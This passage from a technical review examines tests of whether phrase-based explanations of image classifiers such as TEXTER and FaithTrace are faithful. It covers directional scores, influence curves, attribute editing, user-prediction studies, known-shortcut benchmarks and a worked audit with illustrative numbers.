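Yamauchi and colleagues themselves raise two further objections. The test cannot distinguish phrases that share a region, such as "snake body" and "scaly texture", and a relation between two things, such as "group feeding behavior", has no clear region. Phrases that describe nothing visible may also get undeserved credit. Given "distinctive chirping sound", CLIPSeg would probably mark the bird, and the phrase would score as well as the bird's pixels.

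A half-blank photograph is also unlike anything the classifier saw in training. The class score may fall because important evidence is gone or because the blank area disrupts the computation. Comparing methods partly solves this problem, since every method's images have blank areas. But a phrase that matches a large, compact region leaves a different kind of image from one that matches scattered spots, which may affect the score.

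### Moving the features instead of the pixels

The FaithTrace paper intervenes on the feature vector instead of using masks. Yamauchi and colleagues computed the directional score, the slope of the class logit in a phrase's direction, for each method's first phrase on 1,000 ImageNet images. The percentages below are the shares of phrases with a negative score, meaning that moving the feature vector towards the phrase lowers the logit the phrase is supposed to explain.

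| Classifier | Random | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −0.088 (83.0%) | 0.024 (43.8%) | 0.062 (30.9%) | 0.161 (3.7%) |
| ResNet-50 | −0.041 (85.5%) | 0.014 (39.0%) | 0.031 (25.4%) | 0.060 (3.6%) |
| DINO ResNet-50 | −0.598 (76.7%) | 0.328 (35.4%) | 0.460 (29.9%) | 1.425 (2.3%) |
| ViT | −0.014 (62.1%) | 0.024 (42.1%) | 0.056 (27.4%) | 0.138 (0.7%) |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | −0.027 (78.7%) | 0.003 (48.7%) | −0.008 (62.5%) | 0.047 (4.2%) |

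For each photograph, FaithTrace returns the phrase with the highest directional score in the bank, so its column shows the maximum for any method that chooses from the same bank. On a scale where Random is 0% and FaithTrace is 100%, Text-To-Concept reaches 25% on ViT and TEXTER reaches 46%. On ResNet-50, they reach 54% and 71%. For four of the five classifiers, choosing phrases through a concept image gets closer to the most influential phrases than describing the photograph does.

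Random's scores are surprisingly low. The bank contains phrases written to fit the class, yet between 62% and 86% of those that Random picked would lower the class logit. Many of these phrases may describe things the classifier counts against the class, but the measure could also be responsible for the low scores. CLIP's text vectors tend to share a large component that its image vectors lack, so moving an image's features towards any phrase also moves them towards text in general. If this movement lowers a logit, every phrase scores lower, and a negative score is weak evidence about any individual phrase. Scoring phrases written for unrelated classes would show where the neutral point lies. The paper does not include this control, so differences between methods are safer to interpret than the sign of a score.

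### The influence curve

A slope describes only a very small step, and the classifier might respond differently to a larger one. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore also moved the features by measurable amounts, forwards along the phrase's direction $\hat v$ for insertion and backwards for deletion. They set the length of each step relative to the length of the image's feature vector:

$$\alpha_k = \rho_k \|z\|, \qquad \rho_k \in \{0.01,\ 0.02,\ 0.04,\ 0.08,\ 0.16,\ 0.32\}.$$

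With a feature vector of length 50, for example, the steps run from 0.5 to 16.

With a linear head, measuring the raw logit at these steps would add nothing to the directional score $D$. The change is

$$g_c(z + \alpha_k \hat v) - g_c(z) = \alpha_k\, w_c \cdot \hat v = \alpha_k D,$$

and a backward step lowers the logit by the same amount. The six relative steps add up to 0.63, so the sum for insertion and the sum for deletion would both equal $0.63\,\|z\|\,D$. For any one image, this would rank the phrases exactly as $D$ does.

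The influence curve instead uses a confidence based on the margin, the predicted class's lead over its closest rival:

$$m_c(z) = g_c(z) - \max_{j \neq c} g_j(z), \qquad q_c(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_c(z)}}.$$

The insertion value at step $k$ is $q_c(z + \alpha_k \hat v) - q_c(z)$, and the deletion value is $q_c(z) - q_c(z - \alpha_k \hat v)$. Higher is better for both. For example, if a class leads by 2, its confidence is 0.88. A forward step that raises the lead to 3 gives an insertion value of 0.07, and a backward step that lowers it to 1 gives a deletion value of 0.15.

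Measuring the margin instead of the logit can change which phrase scores better. For a photograph of a bulbul, Text-To-Concept returned "pointed crest" (directional score −0.443) and TEXTER returned "perching bird" (0.806). Yet "pointed crest" did better on both halves of the influence curve. Moving towards that phrase lowered the bulbul's logit but must have lowered the logits of the closest rival classes even more.

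The table gives the sums over the six steps, averaged over 1,000 images and each method's first three phrases. Each cell shows insertion followed by deletion, in units of 0.1.

| Classifier | Random | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −0.069 / 0.458 | −0.092 / 0.492 | 0.159 / 0.933 | 0.870 / 1.925 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.018 / 0.090 | 0.002 / 0.096 | 0.099 / 0.220 | 0.323 / 0.479 |
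| DINO ResNet-50 | −0.401 / 1.043 | −0.559 / 0.975 | −0.424 / 1.379 | 0.734 / 3.290 |
| ViT | −0.015 / 0.033 | 0.007 / 0.061 | 0.028 / 0.087 | 0.193 / 0.272 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | −0.732 / 1.317 | −0.832 / 1.286 | −0.737 / 1.304 | 1.103 / 3.974 |

Even Random gets positive deletion scores for all five classifiers, because of how the score is defined. Suppose a class leads two rivals by 2 each, and a phrase's direction does not affect the class's own logit. A forward step raises the first rival by 1, and a backward step raises the second by 1. Either step shrinks the lead to 1, so the insertion value is −0.15 and the deletion value is +0.15. More generally, when the head is linear, the deletion value for the predicted class is always at least as large as the insertion value at the same step. A positive deletion score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, and insertion is the harder test.

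Text-To-Concept has a lower insertion score than Random for four of the five classifiers, although its directional scores are much higher. This may be because a phrase such as "bird in motion" raises the logits of many bird classes at once, including the closest rival's. TEXTER clearly beats Random on insertion for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT, but not for either DINO classifier.

FaithTrace's lead on the influence curve is not guaranteed in the same way, because FaithTrace maximises the slope of the logit, while the curve measures changes in the margin. The result shows that its phrases usually raise the predicted class more than the rivals, even over larger steps. But the test moves the features in the same directions FaithTrace used to choose its phrases. If a direction does not correspond to its phrase, the error affects both the choice of phrase and the test.

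### TEXTER on DINO ViT-S/8

TEXTER beats Text-To-Concept on the directional score for every classifier except DINO ViT-S/8. On that classifier, TEXTER averages −0.008 and 62.5% of its first phrases score negative, compared with 0.003 and 48.7% for Text-To-Concept. The gap of almost 14 percentage points on 1,000 images is too large to be sampling noise. A similar gap appears on 100 images that the classifier got wrong, where 68% of TEXTER's first phrases and 49% of Text-To-Concept's were negative. TEXTER still does better than Random, so its phrases are not arbitrary.

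The results of the other tests are less clear. On the influence curve, Text-To-Concept is ahead when each method gives one phrase, and TEXTER is slightly ahead when each gives three. TEXTER also won the test with CLIPSeg on this encoder, although that test used different images, a retrained head and the merged phrase banks.

Several causes are possible:

- The concept image may contain things that contributed little to the score, since the optimisation neither weights the six units by their contributions nor suppresses the others.
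- The SAE features for this encoder may combine several properties, so that the picture shows the wrong one.
- TEXTER may have found evidence that contributed to the prediction but to which the logit is not very sensitive. In that case, TEXTER and the directional score would be answering different questions.
- The directions that FaithTrace assigns to phrases may be less accurate for this encoder than for the others. Text-To-Concept's score depends on the same directions, so this would make the comparison unreliable rather than show that TEXTER is worse.

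A poor translation of the concept images seems less likely, because TEXTER's lead over Random in CLIP-Score on those images was the second largest among the five classifiers. The agreement test does not explain the result either, since DINO ResNet-50 did much worse on it than DINO ViT-S/8, yet TEXTER's directional score for DINO ResNet-50 was well above Text-To-Concept's. Replacing the concept image with real image patches that activate the same six units could help narrow down the causes. If the scores rose, the synthetic concept image would be the likely cause.

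In the TEXTER paper, Yamauchi and colleagues report phrases such as "burrowing behavior" for a box turtle from DINO ViT-S/8. They infer from these that transformers trained without labels use relations and context as well as appearance. That may be true, but most of TEXTER's first phrases for this classifier have negative directional scores, so the claim needs support from another method.

### The assumed link between a phrase and a feature

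To score a phrase against a photograph, CLIP only has to judge whether the two fit together. The other tests need something more specific. The concept-image test needs CLIP to recognise a property in a synthetic picture, the region test needs CLIPSeg to find the right pixels, and the directional score and influence curve need the aligner to provide the right direction. (The insertion and deletion tests of Akash and colleagues depend less on this link, but only because they do not test the names.)

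In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that CLIP makes such links correctly. They generated 38,400 pictures of birds, each with one attribute that is not normal for its species, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. A vision-language model filtered the pictures, and people checked samples to confirm that the change was visible. Concept bottleneck models and several leading vision-language models, including relatives of CLIP, could not reliably detect the new attribute and often named the original one. Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer attributes from the species instead of detecting them in the image.

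For FaithTrace, this would mean that "orange mottled plumage" partly stands for "brambling" in CLIP's space. Moving the features towards the phrase would then raise the brambling logit even if the classifier did not use the plumage. The aquarium in the goldfish photograph raised the same problem, but here it extends to every phrase typical of one class, which is the kind FaithTrace tends to return. Yamauchi and colleagues regard such distinctive phrases as a sign of success. One could check for this problem by computing the directional score of the class name itself. If "brambling" scored far above every phrase in the bank, a high score might mean only that CLIP's space associates a phrase with the class.

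### Editing the named attribute

A more direct test is to change the named thing in the photograph and run the classifier again. This also requires a model to interpret the phrase, in this case an image editor, but a person can see whether the whiskers are gone from the edited photograph, whereas nobody can check a direction in a 768-dimensional space by looking at it.

Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, use such edits to verify explanations of a classifier's general behaviour. Their method first finds small changes to images that flip the classifier's decision, has a vision-language model describe the changes, and asks a language model to propose rules that would explain them. It then tests each proposed rule:

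1. A vision-language model sorts a set of images by whether they contain the concept.
2. An image editor adds the concept where it is missing and removes it where it is present.
3. The classifier labels the edited images.
4. The causal concept effect is the average difference between the decision with the concept and the decision without it:

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \frac{1}{|X|}\,\Big|\sum_{x \in X} \big(M(x_{\text{with}}) - M(x_{\text{without}})\big)\Big|.$$

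$M$ is 1 if the classifier chooses the class in question and 0 otherwise. An effect of 100% means the concept alone controls the decision.

The team tested the procedure, without giving the method the rules, on 12 classifiers they had trained to follow known rules. Each classifier was trained on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with a rule such as "a yellow rubber object is present". The true rule had the largest effect in 11 cases. In the other, the method first proposed "red object" and "metal object", with effects of 43% and 12%, and found the true rule, "red metal object", when it combined them. The tests of TEXTER and FaithTrace include no comparable check against a known answer.

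Even so, the effects of the true rules ranged only from 24% to 72%, when perfect edits and a perfect classifier would give 100%. Some edits probably failed or left another suitable object in the scene, so the effect is better for ranking explanations than for measuring how important each one is.

Results for a classifier that labels faces "old" or "young" show why a test needs an intervention. The association in the table measures how much information the prediction gives about whether the attribute is present.

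| Attribute | Association with the prediction | Effect of editing it |
|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 29.9% | 6.5% |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1% | 3.0% |
| Wrinkles around the eyes | 20.7% | 9.0% |
| Glasses | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Glasses and wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes | 65.6% | 26.8% |

Of the four single attributes in the table, glasses have the weakest association with the label "old" but the largest effect. Ranking the attributes by association alone would put glasses below the hairline and the wrinkles. The combined edit shows that an attribute with a small effect on its own can still be part of the evidence.

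Other systems use similar interventions. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) records the classifier's score before and after each edit, which can reveal changes too small to flip the decision. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) can test its hypotheses by generating new images, editing them and reading the classifier's scores.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) presents the most careful procedure for single images. The procedure tests vision-language models that explain their own answers. A language model extracts the visual evidence an explanation cites, and an image editor changes that evidence. The edit passes only if it changes more than 10% of the pixels inside the target region and fewer than 30% of those outside. The vision-language model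 then answers the question again and explains its new answer.

An unchanged answer can be correct in this test. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights leaves enough evidence for "car". The model passes if its answer still fits the edited image and its new explanation no longer relies on the headlights. On 300 image-question pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the six models, passing 60% of the time, while the others passed between 44% and 57%. Models commonly failed by updating the answer but still citing evidence that was no longer there.

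A language model judges the answers, and its verdict matched that of two human annotators in 94% of the cases where the annotators agreed with each other. The choice of judge still affects the scores. Gemini's score fell from 0.60 to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 extracted the evidence and judged the answers, with the same image editor. Ding and colleagues also stress that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency, not that the explanation describes the model's internal process.

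One could adapt this procedure to TEXTER and FaithTrace by removing the whisker spots from a cat photograph, checking the edit, and recording the change in the cat logit and the margin. Editing something named by a Random phrase would give a baseline. One could also run the explanation method again on the edited photograph. If it still returned "whisker spots", the phrase must have come from something other than visible whisker spots, perhaps from what CLIP associates with cats. This test would separate "snake body" from "scaly texture", since an editor can smooth the scales and leave the body in place. It would be of little use for phrases such as "foraging behavior", where it is unclear what to change. Neither the TEXTER paper nor the FaithTrace paper includes such a test.

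### Predicting the classifier from its explanations

A correct explanation of how a classifier works should help a person predict what the classifier will do, a property researchers call simulatability. *ConSim* (2025) tests this in three phases. The participant first receives a description of the task and a general explanation of the classifier, then studies examples with the classifier's predictions, and finally predicts its output on new examples. The last phase includes no explanations because they could give the answer away.

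That precaution is essential when the phrases come from a class-specific bank. Anyone who reads "whisker spots" will guess "cat", and most of Random's phrases would probably give away the class just as easily. A test that showed people the explanation and asked them to guess the classifier's prediction would mainly measure how well the bank describes the class.

Participants can also succeed by recognising what is in the picture. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a vision transformer that identifies birds, therefore measures how often participants pick the true species separately from how often they pick the species that the model predicted. The two differ only when the model is wrong, so the images it misclassifies are the most informative. Rio-Torto and colleagues address the problem by having CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, predict the classifier's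 diagnosis from the explanation, from the image and from both together. The explanation is useful to the extent that adding it improves the predictions over the image-only baseline.

CheXagent replaces a human reader there, as a language model does in *ConSim*. This saves money, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns, based on experiments with text classifiers, that a language model can bypass the explanation and predict the label from the input itself. An image model could likewise recognize a cat in a photograph and predict the label without using the explanation.

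Not every user study tests faithfulness. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) asked 100 people to compare generated images with heatmaps of the regions a classifier attends to, and say whether they shared features such as colour, shape or meaning. This measures whether people see a resemblance, not whether the images would help them predict the classifier's behaviour. The heatmaps could also be wrong, because they come from an approximate explanation method.

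A better design would include explanations that the researchers know to be wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter* (2026) does this for charts of data over time. Participants learn to predict a simulated AI's answers from heatmaps that overlap by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part of the chart that determines the answer. A similar study of textual explanations could mix true phrases with plausible ones about evidence the classifier does not use. If participants predicted equally well with both, their success would not be evidence that the explanations were faithful.

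### The tests compared

| Test | What it measures | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the photograph | How well the phrases describe the picture | The classifier's reasons play no part |
| Similarity to the concept image | How well the phrases describe TEXTER's synthetic picture | TEXTER made the reference |
| Insertion and deletion of CLIPSeg's regions | Effect of the pixels that match a phrase | Phrases for the same region get the same result |
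| Directional score | Slope of the class logit in a phrase's direction | The direction may not match the phrase, and FaithTrace maximises this score |
| Influence curve | Change in the class's lead over larger steps | Same directions, and even random phrases get positive deletion scores |
| Editing the named attribute | Effect of a visible change in the photograph | Failed edits, and other evidence that keeps the prediction the same |
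| Predicting the classifier's output | Whether explanations help people anticipate the classifier | People can guess from the picture or from words typical of the class |

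## Using the explanations to find errors and shortcuts

Yamauchi and colleagues used TEXTER to examine why a classifier labelled a photograph of a water snake "stick insect". They merged the phrase banks of the two classes and ran the method once for each class. TEXTER returned phrases such as "slender antennae" and "slender body segments" for "stick insect", and "slithering through vegetation" and "venomous look" for "water snake".

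Yamauchi and colleagues conclude from the insect phrases that the classifier mistook twig-like fragments in the background for an insect's limbs. They measured only which units raised the stick insect logit and which phrases lie closest to the synthetic concept image for those units. That image does not show where in the photograph the evidence was, so "slender body segments" could equally come from the snake, which is also long and thin. Covering the twigs and then the snake, and measuring the stick insect logit each time, would help decide between the two explanations.

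The snake phrases also don't show, as they claim, that evidence for the correct class was still present. Every class has six units that contribute most to its logit, so TEXTER would return phrases even for "teapot" if the bank contained any. The logits are better evidence. If "stick insect" had a logit of 12.0, a logit of 11.8 for "water snake" would mean the classifier found nearly as much evidence for the snake, while a logit of 3.0 would mean it found far less, regardless of which phrases TEXTER returned.

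The example in the FaithTrace paper is a jay that a classifier labelled "little blue heron". Yamauchi and colleagues report these scores for each method's first phrase:

| Method | Phrase | Directional score | Influence curve, insertion | Influence curve, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-To-Concept | "bird in motion" | −0.009 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| TEXTER | "foraging behavior" | −0.011 | −0.01 | 0.62 |
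| FaithTrace | "wetland habitat" | 0.059 | 0.37 | 1.03 |

Most training images of little blue herons show wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that a spurious link between the bird and its background caused the error. They found that the classifier's score for little blue heron rises when the feature vector moves in the direction for "wetland habitat", but they did not remove the wetland from the photograph to see whether the prediction changed.

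The same fact about the training images also supports a different explanation. The aligner may predict a wetland from features that represent the bird, such as blue-grey plumage, as with the goldfish and its aquarium. Many jays have blue feathers, and TEXTER's phrases for little blue heron predictions include "dark blue-gray plumage", so colour is an obvious alternative explanation.

The phrase may also have little to do with this photograph. FaithTrace should rank phrases similarly for all images with the same predicted class, so "wetland habitat" might also come first for a heron on a lawn. The phrase could describe a real bias of the classifier without explaining this error. One could test both ideas with four versions of the photograph, with the jay in its own colours or in brown, against water or grass. If the background is responsible, the heron score should exceed the jay score by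 less on grass than on water, whatever the bird's colour.

### One hundred mistakes per classifier

Yamauchi and colleagues also computed directional scores on 100 misclassified images for each classifier, using each method's first three phrases. Each percentage is the share of phrases with a negative score.

| Classifier | Random | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −0.043 (64.7%) | 0.053 (29.0%) | 0.068 (27.7%) | 0.190 (0%) |
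| ResNet-50 | −0.027 (71.3%) | 0.021 (25.3%) | 0.035 (18.3%) | 0.069 (0.7%) |
| DINO ResNet-50 | −0.243 (59.3%) | 0.502 (26.3%) | 0.668 (22.0%) | 1.700 (0%) |
| ViT | −0.028 (65.7%) | 0.043 (26.7%) | 0.043 (28.3%) | 0.130 (0%) |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | −0.019 (73.7%) | 0.002 (49.7%) | −0.010 (62.3%) | 0.044 (2.0%) |

FaithTrace again scores highest by construction, so comparing the two older methods, TEXTER and Text-To-Concept, is more informative. They tie on ViT, although TEXTER was clearly ahead on the general sample of 1,000 images (0.045 against 0.019). With one phrase instead of three, TEXTER is ahead again (0.055 against 0.039), so the tie may be due to the small sample.

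The influence curves are much higher on the mistakes than on the general sample. For ResNet-50, FaithTrace's insertion score rises from 0.03 to 0.14. The higher scores don't mean that the explanations of mistakes are better, because a classifier's lead is probably smaller when it is wrong, and the same change in the lead then affects the confidence more. Raising a lead from 0 to 1 increases the confidence from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 4 to 5 increases the confidence only from 0.98 to 0.99.

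None of these scores measures whether a phrase names the cause of the mistake. They also consider only the predicted class or its closest rival, which may not be the correct class. To look for the cause of an error, one could instead use the difference between the gradients of the logits of the wrong and correct classes.

### Comparing architectures by their phrases

TEXTER can also explain the same prediction by several classifiers. For one goldfish photograph, it produced "bright orange coloration" for the two ordinary ResNets and "glass aquarium" for DINO ViT-S/8. For a spoonbill, it produced phrases about two birds together, such as "group feeding behavior", for both transformers. These examples are part of the evidence for Yamauchi and colleagues' claim that transformers use context as well as appearance.

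A few chosen pictures cannot establish that transformers rely on context more than ResNets do. Suppose a ResNet and a transformer each return a context phrase for 20% of photographs, independently of each other. Out of 1,000 photographs, about 160 will have a context phrase from the transformer only, and about 160 will have one from the ResNet only, so a figure could be filled with examples supporting either conclusion. Some of the published examples already fit the claim badly. For a Bedlington terrier, ViT and ResNet-50 both returned phrases about the silver-grey coat, and DINO ViT-S/8 returned a "sheep-like face" and a narrow muzzle, so all three models described the dog's appearance.

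Each classifier also has its own SAE and aligner, and a difference in either could change the phrases.

A better comparison could use the existing classifiers, which include a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained with labels, and one of each trained with DINO. One could generate explanations of the same random sample of photographs for all four, have people sort the phrases by whether they describe appearance or context, without knowing which classifier each came from, and compare the counts. Replacing the backgrounds and measuring the change in the logits would then show whether the classifiers with more context phrases depend more on context.

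### Classifiers with a known shortcut

A stronger check uses a classifier whose shortcut is known in advance. A textual method passes if its explanations mention the shortcut for that classifier but not for a similar classifier that lacks the shortcut. Neither the TEXTER paper nor the FaithTrace paper includes such a test, but researchers have tested several related methods this way.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report on a contest to find hidden triggers in a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A trigger is something in a picture that makes the network predict a particular wrong class. Five teams tried to identify four secret triggers by any means they liked:

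| Trigger | Class it produces | How often it works | Teams that named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24% | 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32% | 3 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 18% | 4 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40% | 3 |

TextCAVs, the forerunner of FaithTrace, named all four, as did a method that generates pictures instead of text. The TextCAVs result is encouraging for FaithTrace because both methods rank phrases by the slope of the logit. But the automated version of TextCAVs subtracted the scores of a clean network, which removes the phrases that any classifier would produce. It also took its candidate words from all the ImageNet classes, while FaithTrace's bank for a lawn mower would probably not include "spoon".

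Other triggers in the contest changed the style of the whole picture, for instance by giving it the texture of jellybeans. Casper and colleagues found that people still struggled to identify these triggers, even with the interpretability tools.

In the chest X-ray test described earlier, Nicolson and colleagues planted a link between collapsed lungs and medical devices. The share of the 50 leading sentences that described the disease fell from 56% to 4%, while more of them named devices. Standard testing could have missed the problem, because the biased classifier scored 0.81 for collapsed lungs on test images with the same bias (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On ordinary images, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary classifier.

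DEXTER, by Carnemolla and colleagues, explains a classifier without needing any photographs. A language model fills a blank in a prompt, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the prompt, and the classifier scores the image. DEXTER adjusts the language model's input until the images score highly for a class, and the words in the blank become the explanation. For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, all eight words described surroundings: "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. For a classifier of blond hair trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men, two of the four words were "woman" and "girl".

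Carnemolla and colleagues also used the words to repair the classifiers. They sorted the images into groups based on the words, then retrained the classifiers with a method that prioritizes the group with the worst results. Accuracy in that group rose from 62.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 91.3% on CelebA, about as high as with the true group labels. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar gain for classifiers of skin lesions and knee X-rays, where a vision-language model helped detect the shortcuts.

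The Waterbirds test has no control. Stable Diffusion may draw seabirds when the prompt mentions the sea, so a classifier that ignores backgrounds might produce some of the same words. In another test, Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell faces aged 20–29 from faces aged 50–59, one on data with too many young men and older women, and the other on balanced data as a control. DEXTER generated 50 pictures per class, and GPT-4o mini captioned them and wrote a report on possible bias.

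Both reports on the biased classifier mentioned the gender skew, and both reports on the balanced one concluded that the class was not biased. But the report on the biased classifier's younger class described the excess of men as slight and also suspected a bias in skin tone and facial features, so a reader would not have known which of these was the planted cue. The people who rated the four reports between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5 already knew the cue, so their ratings don't show whether someone who didn't know it could identify it from the reports.

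When a model is asked to explain its answer, the explanation can omit the same kind of cue. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) tested vision-language models that explain their own answers. All cited the surroundings at significant rates on Waterbirds, but none cited gender as a reason for a hair colour on CelebA. DEXTER derived "woman" from the classifier's scores, which do not depend on what a model includes in its explanation.

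The largest collection of known shortcuts comes from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Each of its 130 models combines an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when some attribute is missing, such as a beach behind a bird. The agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names the attribute a model seems to rely on, tests that answer, and revises it if the results contradict it. For the models with strong shortcuts, a language model chose the agent's answers over those of three simpler methods in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie.

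Ten further models depended on two attributes. The agent found both attributes in four out of five cases when the model needed both, but in only one out of five when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. TEXTER and FaithTrace do not stop early, but they would need a different test because these composite models have no single feature vector from which a head computes the score.

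*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) looks for shortcuts in the training data. It trains an SAE on CLIP's features and finds concepts that are unusually common in a class without being essential to it. It estimates, for example, that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches. In a test on datasets with known biases, it retrieved the ten images that most strongly showed each suspected cue. All ten contained the true cue on Waterbirds and CelebA, and about 73% did on NICO++, a harder dataset. The method shows which shortcuts a classifier could have learned, but not whether it learned them. It could supply a concept bank with phrases that language models would not generate.

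*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) has a design that could be used to test TEXTER and FaithTrace. It pastes pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and adds a shortcut, which is a coloured patch, a particular background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, where 10% would be chance. A second test set assigns the shortcuts at random, so the drop in accuracy shows how much the classifier depends on them. A faithful method should name the patch more often as that drop grows, and hardly ever for a classifier trained with random patches. The bank would have to include the true cue and several false ones. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses more realistic data, mapping shortcuts in ResNets and vision transformers on Waterbirds, skin lesions and chest X-rays. One could compare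 its maps with the regions that TEXTER's phrases describe.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this audit of the jay photograph are invented. The classifier, a vision transformer with an SAE, gives "little blue heron" a logit of 9.0 and "jay" a logit of 8.2.

1. Switch off the selected units. Removing the six units that contribute most to the heron logit lowers it by 3.0, but also lowers the jay logit by 2.9. The heron still leads, so these units probably encode something the two birds share. The auditor selects six units again, this time by their contribution to the heron's lead. Removing these lowers the heron logit by 1.9 and the jay logit by 0.4, and the prediction changes to "jay". Removing six other units of similar activity shifts the lead by only 0.1. If no small group of units had an effect, the evidence would be spread widely or lie in the reconstruction error, and a short phrase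 would be misleading.

2. Check the concept image. The classifier labels it "lakeside", and the heron is not among the first five classes. This warning sign could mean that the optimisation failed, but units for water would also produce a picture of water. The auditor therefore collects real image patches that strongly activate the six units. They show ripples and reeds, so the auditor uses them in place of the concept image. If they had nothing visible in common, the auditor would stop looking for words.

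3. Compare the phrases. The best phrase in the heron bank is "patient stance", with a similarity of 0.19, but "steering wheel" reaches 0.18. The bank evidently lacks the right phrase. The auditor adds phrases about jays and about many kinds of surroundings, and "reedy pond" comes first with 0.26. It stays first with a different set of patches. If the order had changed each time, the auditor would not rely on any of the phrases.

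4. Compute directional scores for the heron's lead over the jay. "Reedy pond" scores 0.05, while phrases from unrelated classes average −0.01. "Patient stance" scores −0.03, so the auditor drops it. A negative score for "reedy pond" would not have ruled it out, because the score measures sensitivity and the units were selected by contribution. But the case for the pond would then have depended entirely on the next step.

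5. Edit the photograph. Replacing the pond with a lawn turns the heron's lead of 0.8 into a deficit of 1.3. Replacing it with another pond leaves a lead of 0.7, so the editing itself does little damage. Painting the jay brown leaves a lead of 0.6. If the lawn had made no difference, the auditor would have withdrawn the phrase, however well it did in the earlier steps.

6. Try other photographs. The auditor places 50 correctly classified jays in front of ponds, and the classifier labels 12 of them "little blue heron". In front of lawns, it labels none of them that way.

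The auditor can conclude that the pond changed this prediction from jay to heron, and that water does the same for about a quarter of the other jays. The audit doesn't show whether the classifier needs water to recognise a heron, and the auditor would have to test it on images of herons on lawns to find out. The obvious fix is to add photographs of jays near water to the training set, retrain the classifier and repeat the last step of the audit.
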